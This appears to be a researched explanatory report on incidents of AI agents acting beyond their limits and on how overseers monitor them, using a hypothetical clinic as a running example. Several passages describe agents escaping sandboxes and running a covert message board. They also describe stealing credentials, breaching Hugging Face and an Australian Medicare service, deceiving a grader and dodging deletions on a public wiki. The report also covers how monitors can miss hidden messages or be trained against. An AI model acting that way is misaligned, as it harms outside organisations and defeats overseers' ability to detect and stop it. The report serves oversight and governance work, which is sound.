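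Many traces were millions of tokens long, so the researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and checked samples by hand. These assistants made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose traces they read, and could make deceptive behaviour sound harmless.

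GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case in which it lied to them, but they could not rule out lying, especially since reading about agents that colluded might have encouraged it to collude too. The counts of messages and agents on the board are more reliable than the findings about motives, because most of the counts came from simple text searches, while the findings about motives depend on a model's interpretation.

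OpenAI also influenced what the public could learn. It set the dates and agreed on the questions, could remove non-public information, and allowed at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their awareness that a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report marks.

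### Agents on a public wiki

In a separate case, outside researchers collected about 18,000 posts that agents had left on the public internet, mostly on an old German-language wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to the company. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident, which is stronger evidence than the names alone. It called the incident an instance of misalignment in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

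These agents had to look up facts on the web and answer questions within a time limit. They were supposed to read websites without writing to them. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates their first lists of links on the wiki to May 24. Activity surged on June 16, and agents made about 13,000 edits within a week. Many had received questions that others had already answered, so a posted answer could save them the search.

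A moderator had begun deleting the pages without writing to the agents. On June 19, an agent noticed that the pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and posted a notice that told the others where to find a backup.

Fortune describes the agents as trying to hide from people who wanted to limit their communication. The notice shows that its author recognised that the clean-up was deliberate. But the public posts do not include the agents' reasoning, so we cannot tell from them whether the agent considered the moderator's wishes or treated the deletions as a technical fault to work around. Wijk and colleagues could often settle such questions for the Hugging Face agents because they had the raw traces.

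The wiki agents were probably not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Two days after its first article, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers believe the two groups were separate, since the wiki agents had permission to use the web and did not need to escape from a sandbox. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that other people were finding similar posts elsewhere within hours of the first news reports, though many of these finds remained unconfirmed.

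Agents running models from outside OpenAI have behaved the same way. The law firm Steptoe describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate agents, most of them running Anthropic's Mythos 5, used a public code repository as a message board. They left instructions and files there that later agents used.

### Is communication the problem?

OpenAI trains models to divide a task among several agents, which exchange information through a tool that OpenAI provides. It does not regard communication between agents as a problem in itself. In its view, the problem in July was that agents with different tasks found their own way to work together outside this arrangement.

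The clinic could not book appointments without messages between its agents, so a general ban would make little sense. But OpenAI's findings suggest that training agents to cooperate also led some to communicate without authorisation. In rare cases during training, agents without the official tool left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves. Others found the notes, inferred that other agents were present and began to reply. OpenAI believes that this grew out of training with the official tool, where working with other agents is useful. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

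An agent that has learned to value collaborators may look for them even when its designers meant it to work alone. To keep such agents apart, designers have to examine every service the agents share, as well as leaving out the messaging tool. Giving each sandbox its own package store would have prevented agents from seeing what others had fetched or leaving them notes there. It would have used more storage and would not have stopped all communication, since agents that reached the internet also exchanged files through outside services. But it would have made the benchmark more informative, because the score of an agent that has read a thousand others' notes does not measure what that agent can do alone.

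## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: what reached staff and outsiders

None of the agents told a person about the message board, but OpenAI staff came across it at least twice before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates, in UTC, to work out who knew what and when.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using the first message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | That team |
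| June 27 | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to ExploitGym and the board, and let the test continue | On-call responders |
| July 4–6 | Artifactory failed. Responders found an administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw | Responders and their leaders, but the leaders did not know about the board |
| July 7–8 | Cybersecurity tests resumed. A day later, agents were back on the internet and had started a new board | OpenAI mentions nobody who noticed |
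| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI mentions no staff who noticed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | The public, but not who was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data | OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity on Artifactory accounts, and OpenAI began stopping the tests | OpenAI's responders |
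| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

OpenAI's blog post on the incident lists the rebuilt Artifactory under July 8, but the technical report records it as online at 01:16 on July 6. Tests resumed on July 7, so if the later date were right, they would have restarted on the compromised service.

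The two companies made the connection on July 20 by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and had found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation.

### Found in June, wiped in July

OpenAI first described the message board publicly on August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, saying that staff had found the board and shut it down. Three weeks later, the technical report stated that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know in early July that the board existed.

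The two accounts are compatible because some people found the board and others removed it. On-call responders identified it on June 27. The responders who rebuilt Artifactory in July were dealing with a break-in, and OpenAI describes the loss of the messages as a side effect of their work. Willison's notes on the conference talk describe agents consistently using the board to share credentials, techniques and progress. OpenAI had been investigating for more than two weeks by the time of the talk, so the talk is poor evidence of what its staff understood in early July.

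Wiping the board by accident also left the agents free to start another. The July repairs removed the shared login from new tests and blocked the routes that agents had used to become administrators, but the agents created the folders for the new board without logging in.

### Four ways to miss a warning

The clinic's manager might fail to act on a similar warning for any of four reasons. There may be no monitor reading the scheduling agent's traces. A receptionist may notice appointments with questions in their titles but take them for typing errors. An engineer may understand what the titles mean but tell nobody. Or the manager may receive an alert and understand it but let the agents carry on. A new monitor would help only in the first case.

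All four failures occurred at OpenAI.

| Evidence | Failure |
|---|---|
| Monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the July tests | Activity not monitored |
| Four days after the attack ended, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a worried customer | Activity not monitored |
| Responders repaired Artifactory in early July, and tests resumed without anyone grasping what the agents' messages meant | Signal not recognised |
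| A team saw the board in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it | Signal not passed to the right team |
| Staff identified the board on June 27 and let the test continue | Decision not taken |

OpenAI already had monitors that read reasoning in many of its main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but they did not cover these tests. The traces recorded the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so on July 17 OpenAI had a record of the attack but did not know to look for it.

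The late-May sighting is the hardest to classify, because OpenAI does not identify the team or explain what it did next. A critical blog post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, concludes that on several occasions a team saw the board and decided not to interfere, halt work or tell its superiors. OpenAI does report a decision not to halt the test for June 27, but for May it reports only that a team saw the activity. If the team thought the messages were trivial, it failed to recognise their importance, though reporting them to the security staff would still have let somebody else judge.

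Stopping the June test would not by itself have prevented the July attack, which came from later runs. But the stop would have come two days before agents first ran their own add-ons inside Artifactory and about a week before the outage. The restart on July 7 mattered at least as much. By then the responders knew that something in the research environment had taken over Artifactory, and all tests could have waited until they understood why.

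OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its blog post of the same day says they "should" have. OpenAI also acknowledges weaknesses in how staff escalated the warnings, and is still reviewing the practices behind them.

### Pausing unless the alert is false

OpenAI now requires monitors to read the reasoning of any agent whose model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and evaluation that involves tools. For its more powerful Astra-class models, the requirement covers all use with tools. The monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass security controls.

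When a monitor finds something, the process is as follows:

1. The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes.
2. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff at any time of day or night. They may end the experiment.
3. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

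On June 27 the alert was genuine, but staff judged that the test could continue. Under the new rule, a genuine severe alert leads to a pause even if responders think the activity is harmless. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on which alerts count as severe, and a network scan might not. OpenAI is still writing those definitions. It plans to include unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover a message board, and to specify who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

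A faster response on July 19 could have limited what the agents reached. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secure store, including credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alert. Just over an hour later, they took control of the machine running Artifactory. If OpenAI had used both half-hours in full, the pause would have come at 13:03. However, OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule for monitors that read reasoning, and this alert came from a conventional security tool.

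The rule also relies on someone responding when paged. OpenAI is building a system to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and another to let staff stop every run of a given type at once.

### Replaying the attack

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have caught the agents' early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The first breach in OpenAI's timeline is at 04:38 on July 11, when a Hugging Face server returned confidential settings. The page would therefore have gone out by early July 10, nine days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

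The page might still have come too late to protect a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. By 08:30 on July 9, agents had already run code in that customer's application, and OpenAI does not say exactly when the page would have gone out.

Replaying an incident is a weak test of a monitor when the developer already knows what happened. OpenAI used the findings of its investigation to make its review monitors better at spotting similar behaviour, and has not explained how much of that work went into the monitors it now runs. The replay result doesn't show how well the current monitors would detect an attack that looks different.

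The replay also doesn't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms, and OpenAI's report gives no false-alarm rate. Suppose a test uses 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one in a thousand. Staff would get 30 false pages, with half an hour to rule out each one, and might start to dismiss pages too readily. A replay can't show what people would have done after the page, either. In June, people received an alert and let the test continue.

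The July agents were also unusually easy to monitor. They openly discussed their attempts to deceive the grader in their reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. Their tampering did not alter the logs that OpenAI's monitors see. Later agents that know a monitor reads their reasoning may be less open.

### The breach in Australia

After July, OpenAI searched its older records for other organisations that its agents had affected. It found that on June 18 an experimental model had broken into a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model found a way to run commands on the server, copied internal files and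 wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed medical records.

Agents also used an exposed key to query a health reporting system in Victoria, and obtained configuration data and logs from a crime statistics site in New South Wales. Their attempts to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare failed.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on August 11, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The account of the later stages comes mainly from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

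| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Breach to discovery by OpenAI | 54 days |
| Discovery to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency responsible | 30 days |
| Email to the agency's first look at it | About 36 hours |
| Email to the agency's report to the national cyber agency | 5 days |
| Email to the prime minister's office learning of the breach | 9 days |

Newspapers usually give the delay as 84 days, the sum of the first two rows. For most of that time, nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach, so the remedy was better monitoring. For the last 30 days, OpenAI knew but had not told the agency.

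Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to notify Services Australia and then used a public mailbox. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI attributes the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking first has some merit, since a vague or mistaken warning can waste a security team's time. But OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while the statement it published on September 28 lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. After a month of checking, OpenAI had still not settled whether credentials were accessed, which was one of the first things the agency needed to know. If Services Australia had received an incomplete warning in August, it could have looked for stolen credentials itself.

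The government caused some of the later delay. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The email arrived well before anyone who could act on it received it, as happened with the clinic's alert in an unopened inbox.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates. He also said that OpenAI was reviewing agents' activity back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting laws.

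OpenAI had been much quicker to notify JFrog, which learned of the flaw in its Artifactory software a day after responders found the break-in. Security teams routinely report flaws to the companies that make the software, but OpenAI had no comparable routine for telling a government that one of its own models had broken in.

### Which incidents OpenAI publishes

*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on September 16, introduced a procedure for disclosing such incidents. Any employee can flag a case for safety and alignment teams to investigate, so a team like the one that saw the board in May now has an obvious place to report it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases,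 including many that involve outsiders, have no fixed timetable.

OpenAI confirmed that the Hugging Face incident would have been on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The six reports OpenAI published with the framework did not mention the Australian breach, although OpenAI had emailed the agency six days earlier. Tom's Hardware points out that the slow track would explain the omission, and that OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible" in such cases.

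Waiting until the owner has closed a security hole makes sense for a public report, but not for a private warning to the owner, which needs a much shorter deadline.

Critics also objected to OpenAI's silence about the agents on the German-language wiki. Reuters reported that company officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The same article notes that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public.

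OpenAI also argued that no clear standard exists for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* disputes this because OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The article accepts OpenAI's distinction between a security breach and a research finding, but that distinction is less clear to the people affected, such as the wiki's moderator.

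In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that OpenAI updated its early account to rule out any involvement of Astra, then its next model. The technical report later disclosed that a model from the same family, with different final training, had regained administrator access to Artifactory on July 19. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the model and the test were separate from those behind the Hugging Face attack. But a reader of the updated account could easily have concluded that the problem did not extend to Astra's family. Dubach argues that corrections are not a failure as long as the company dates them and makes them openly.

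### What the outside investigators could check

AI executives demanded more detail within days of the disclosure, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, then published it on August 26, the same day Wijk and colleagues published their investigation.

The investigators' access grew as they worked. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit in late July. It invited them back after they questioned, in their first report, how the company had assembled the data. After they noted gaps in their second report, OpenAI invited them again and provided a fuller set of traces. They describe OpenAI as forthcoming.

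The terms were more restrictive for publication. The private report that Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. The public version was limited to 30 quotations, so it paraphrases some of these passages and marks the paraphrases with curly brackets. When OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on a description of what was missing. A statement on the front page had to disclose whether OpenAI had removed anything important without such a description. Readers can therefore tell that important gaps exist, but they cannot check the paraphrases against the originals. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators corrected it and changed its structure, emphasis and tone.

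The agreed period for the investigation began on June 26, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited it to July 7–13. The choice of questions restricted the investigation more than the dates did. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, the events during training in May, and the break-in on July 19. Wijk and colleagues did not see the technical report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

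They could therefore establish a great deal about what the agents knew, but very little about what the staff knew. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the sighting in May, the decision on June 27 and what its leaders understood in July. To find out why staff let the June test continue, an investigator would need the on-call team's messages from that day and interviews with the people who wrote them.

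## What human overseers receive: logging rules, telemetry and a governance framework

No monitor received the traces that OpenAI recorded during the July attack. Even when a monitor does receive a trace, the trace passes through several programs before a person sees any of it, and each program can leave something out.

Suppose the clinic's records agent again tells the scheduling agent that Maria Lopez's heart "no longer pumps as it should". The practice manager might find out as follows:

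1. Code around the agent creates a span, a timed record of one operation such as a model call or a tool call. Spans from the same task share an identifier and together form the trace.
2. A collector, a program that receives spans from all the agents, filters them and sends them to storage.
3. The monitor reads the stored spans and raises an alert.
4. A dashboard shows the manager the alert, along with totals such as the day's bookings and errors.
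5. The manager opens the trace, decides whether the message was a problem and, if necessary, stops the agents.

The clinic may keep only a sample of spans to save money, so the message might never reach the monitor. The collector may delete text that looks personal, the monitor may miss the paraphrase, and the manager may have forty other alerts to read.

### What the standard fields leave out

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for telemetry, the data that software produces about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to the fields in a span, so a monitor can read records from different vendors' agents. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents, and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools. Both separate ordinary fields from those that a developer has to switch on.

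| Normally recorded, where available | Recorded only if someone switches it on |
|---|---|
| Agent's name, ID, version and description | Instructions to the agent |
| Conversation ID | Messages the model received |
| Model requested and model that replied | Text the model wrote |
| Number of tokens in and out | – |
| Tool's name, type and call ID | What the agent sent to the tool and what came back |
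| Type of error, if any | – |

With these defaults, the manager could see that the records agent's model had read 900 tokens and written 45 without an error, and that the scheduling agent had then used the calendar. Neither she nor the monitor could see the sentence about Maria's heart. The default fields are more useful for spotting an unrecognised agent or a sudden rise in database queries.

By default, OpenTelemetry leaves content out because it is often long and sensitive, and the engineers who maintain a system may have no right to read what its users wrote. Developers can keep this default, put the content in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data, which would let the clinic give engineers the spans and reserve the text for the manager. The conventions don't yet specify how to write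 the reference, and TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* warns developers not to treat them as finished. Security advice favours recording more, and TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* recommends logging inputs, outputs, the model's reasoning, handoffs and human interventions in a form that nobody can alter.

Even a full-text log may not show what went wrong. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best of three early methods found the step responsible for a multi-agent failure in only 14.2% of cases. It also cites a study of existing agent logs, which rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The manager couldn't tell from such a log whether she had approved a booking before or after an agent changed it.

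Information can also disappear when software shortens an agent's context to make room. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia describe, the shortened versions kept an average of 17% of the user's constraints. Someone reading the trace might see an agent ignore an instruction without realising that the agent no longer had it.

Their remedy is a record of every transfer between an agent's context, its memory, its environment and other agents. Each record identifies what went in, what came out, who authorised the transfer and which checks ran. The code around the agent writes it, because a model may misreport what it read. Each record also contains a fingerprint of the one before:

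hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where rᵢ is the content of record i and H is the function that computes the fingerprint. If someone changes record 12, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in record 13. In 240 test runs with deliberate faults, these records exposed violations that logs of tool calls missed. The design assumes an honest operator, since an operator who controls the store could rewrite the whole chain. It also can't cover a channel that nobody logs.

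### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets rules for logging and oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who is responsible | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, override it and stop it |
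| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to competent people with authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The clinic's booking system would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that decided which emergency patients to treat first would.

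Systems already in use on those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private hospital could therefore install a triage system in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

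The start date for Article 73 is less clear. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an annotated copy of the law, gives August 2, 2026, and the postponement does not mention that article. But Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates for incident reporting as for the other duties. The bank's reading makes practical sense because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

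Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a likely link to its system, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident is a widespread infringement or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes.

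These rules did not apply to OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare service, but they address the same kind of delay. However, Article 73 requires a report to the authorities but does not require warning the organisation whose server an agent has entered.

According to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the log has to help identify risks, support the provider's monitoring after sale and let the deployer monitor the system. Article 12 does not list the fields the log must contain. OpenTelemetry's default fields would show that the clinic's agents had run, but not that a diagnosis had reached the calendar company, so a developer who kept those defaults in a high-risk system could find it hard to show that the log helps identify risks.

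Deployers also need evidence that oversight takes place. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not enough. A deployer should be able to show who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and whom they contact next. It also needs a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

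The July regulation also gives the EU's AI Office powers that OpenAI's outside investigators lacked. For the systems it supervises, the office may inspect a company's records, order it to preserve data and question its staff. If a company refuses, the office may impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

### When several firms run the agents

The Act places duties on the provider and deployer of each system. Suppose the clinic rents its records agent from one firm and its scheduling agent from another, while the calendar company runs its own agent. If a diagnosis ends up in the calendar, each firm may have a complete log of its own part. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require the firms to use a common identifier for a booking, so it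 may be impossible to join the logs.

It may also be unclear who should report an incident. In a high-risk system, the clinic would have to inform the provider immediately, but it might not know which firm's agent had caused the leak, or whether the leak resulted from how the agents worked together. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The July regulation made breaches of that duty subject to fines. The firms could use that agreement to arrange access to one another's logs. The regulation mentions agentic AI only as one category in a list for appointing the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

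*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the research organisation Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, treats this problem as central. It divides deployments into three tiers according to the rules that bind all the agents.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example at the clinic | What the manager can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | The clinic's three agents | Every trace the clinic keeps |
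| Federated governance | Several organisations under shared rules | The calendar company's agent, under a contract | The clinic's traces and whatever the contract lets her see |
| Open environment | No common authority | An unknown agent that writes on a patient's behalf | The clinic's traces, including the messages it receives |

A clinic can change tiers without noticing when a patient starts using a personal agent to write messages to its orchestrator, which was built to correspond with people. The clinic is then exchanging information with an agent it cannot inspect or stop. The clinic's manager also can't recall data from the calendar company on her own authority, so she should settle access to logs and deletion in the contract beforehand.

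The companies that Gradient Institute consulted rarely connected agents to one another by design, and their customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time. Many companies have therefore yet to face the problems that the institute analyses for the second and third tiers.

### Too much to review

Even when one organisation governs every agent, its overseers may be unable to keep up. Gradient Institute calls this oversight saturation. If the clinic makes 300 bookings a day and each involves six messages or tool calls, the manager has 1,800 events to review, which would take her 15 hours at 30 seconds each. People in this position start to approve things by reflex, rely too heavily on the automated output and gradually lose the skills to question it, and nobody may notice until a serious error gets through.

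Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite cybersecurity as a precedent for monitoring agents. Security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. In security operations centres, 71% of staff report burnout. Overseers of agents may also need more specialised knowledge than security analysts do. Deciding whether a bank's agent discriminated against a customer takes longer than confirming that a password was stolen.

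Storage and automated checks are also expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank could not practically keep and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call of the agents that handle its new customers. Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's outputs for policy violations, at first added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more expensive one only on what the light check flagged. The cost of such an arrangement is

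total = a + p × b,

where a is the cost of the light check, b the cost of the expensive one and p the share that the light check flags. For instance, if the light check costs 0.5%, the expensive one costs 23% and the light check flags 2% of the traffic, the total is 0.5 + 0.02 × 23, or about 1%. The weakness is that whatever the light check misses never gets the expensive one.

Random sampling also saves money, but it is bad at catching rare leaks. Srikumar and Nguyen mention that network engineers may log one data packet in a thousand. If the clinic logged one booking in a thousand and 100 bookings contained a leak, the log would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The sample would still show the system's usual workload reasonably well.

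Slow detection matters more with agents because they work quickly. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before the company caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. A scheduling agent that makes one booking a minute could expose 120 patients' data in that time. Srikumar and Nguyen do not explain how Meta found the exposure, so the case doesn't show which check would have ended it sooner. Even a 30-minute limit like OpenAI's for severe alerts would allow 30 such bookings, so the clinic should block the most harmful actions until someone has approved them.

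Both Gradient Institute and Srikumar and Nguyen recommend concentrating attention where the risk is highest. The clinic could sort its agents' actions like this:

| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Search for free slots, save a preference for afternoons | A fixed rule allows it, and the manager sees weekly totals |
| Book an appointment using only the approved fields | It goes ahead, the monitor checks it, and the manager reads a random sample |
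| Send free text to the calendar company, cancel many appointments, use a new tool | The agent waits for the manager's approval |

If ten actions a day need approval and each takes three minutes, the manager spends half an hour on them. Gradient Institute also recommends a fixed limit on each reviewer's workload. When the queue exceeds that limit, the clinic slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or brings in another reviewer. Judging risk in advance is the hardest part. A booking may look harmless even if its title carries a message to another agent, so the manager should sample the approved-field bookings as well.

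The clinic can test her reviews by planting errors in her queue, such as a booking for an invented patient with a diagnosis in the notes. Someone else has to keep the list of planted errors, and the software has to stop those bookings from going out if she approves them. If she catches 14 of 20, her catch rate is 70%, but with so few tests the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%.

Gradient Institute also suggests using past cases for which reviewers have first established the right answer with plenty of time. The clinic then compares those answers with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. A large gap would suggest that the manager needs fewer cases more than training. The clinic should also record what she does after she spots an error. OpenAI's staff recognised the agents' message board on June 27 and let the test continue, so an assessment that counted only detection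 would have given them a perfect score.

Some critics would rather restrict agents than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen answer that restrictions prevent only the failures someone has foreseen. The two approaches are complementary, because an agent that cannot send free text to the calendar company leaves the manager fewer messages to check.

### Records that no one can piece together

Even with plenty of time, an overseer may not understand what happened. Each agent's log may be readable, but the reasons for a decision are spread across several logs. Gradient Institute calls this oversight illegibility. There may also be no single step to blame, as with the two messages that together revealed Ana's chemotherapy.

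One of the framework's controls is a readable form for every handoff. It would include the sender, the recipient, the objective, the task and the relevant context. For Maria's booking, the clinic might use this version:

| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Time and booking number | 10:42, booking 2281 | Software |
| From and to | Records agent to scheduling agent | Software |
| Objective | Arrange a follow-up | Agent |
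| Task | Find 30 minutes with a cardiologist within two weeks | Agent |
| Context | Note about access to the building | Agent |
| Label of the note | {medical} | Software |

The manager can understand this without reading the full message. However, an agent that mentions Maria's heart failure in the note may say only that the note is about access. Shah and Kathrotia advise against relying on the model's own account, so software should fill in every field it can. The manager would then see the label {medical} and know to open the note, even though the agent's description sounds harmless.

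Another control is an interaction graph, which shows agents as points and the information passing between them as lines. The manager can quickly spot a new line, such as one from the records agent to the calendar company. But if agents left each other notes in appointment titles, the notes would look like ordinary bookings. To reveal these exchanges, the clinic would have to include the calendar in the graph and track which agents read entries that others had written.

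The clinic can test these tools by picking a finished booking and asking a reviewer to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have stepped in. Gradient Institute suggests measuring the reviewer's accuracy, the time taken and the number of handoffs missed. It presents its controls as options and does not measure how well they work. When it applies several of them to the AI Village's invented mailing list, it acknowledges that none would have completely solved the problem.

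### Why monitor scores should stay out of training

A developer might want to use the monitor's findings to train better agents. Suppose the training reward is

R = T − λm,

where T is the score for the task, m is the monitor's estimate of how suspicious the agent's behaviour was, and λ determines how much that counts. An agent can raise R by behaving better, but also by writing messages that the monitor doesn't recognise as suspicious. Training rewards both, and the developer sees the same fall in m either way.

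Gradient Institute advises developers not to use monitor scores or the content of messages between agents in any training signal. Overseers can read much of what current agents write because language models learned from human text, but further training could make that writing less readable. Software that paraphrases messages between agents would disrupt many, but not all, hidden codes.

Following this advice means giving up an easy source of training data. Staff can still investigate alerts, remove permissions or redesign a task. The clinic does not train its agents, but their vendors might, so its contracts should forbid vendors from training on the monitor's scores. The clinic should also avoid choosing between agents by counting alerts, since the agent with the fewest may be the hardest to monitor. Planted leaks and manual audits would give a fairer comparison.

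### How much of the log should anyone read?

The AI Act does not settle the conflict between full logs and data minimisation. Data protection law can override its six-month minimum for keeping logs, but the Act doesn't specify how much text a log needs. Shah and Kathrotia's design makes the conflict worse because, to preserve provenance, it keeps the conversation each stored memory came from for as long as the memory exists. If the clinic remembers for three years that Maria prefers afternoons, it also has to keep the conversation in which she mentioned it.

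There are several ways to limit who reads such a log.

| Access | How it works | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted | Software removes private details for every reader | A stolen log reveals less | The manager may be unable to confirm what leaked, and paraphrases get through |
| Tiered | Engineers see the standard fields, and the manager also sees the text | The manager can investigate immediately | Anyone who takes over her account can read everything |
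| On request | The manager opens one booking at a time and gives a reason | It discourages browsing and leaves a record of each access | It takes time, and she has to know which booking to open |

Redaction is the weakest basis for oversight. Filters often miss paraphrases, so a redacted log might keep the sentence about Maria's heart but remove the name the manager needs to find her. If the collector does the redaction, the full text has already left the agent's machine. If software on that machine redacts the log first, the monitor has to run there too to check the full text.

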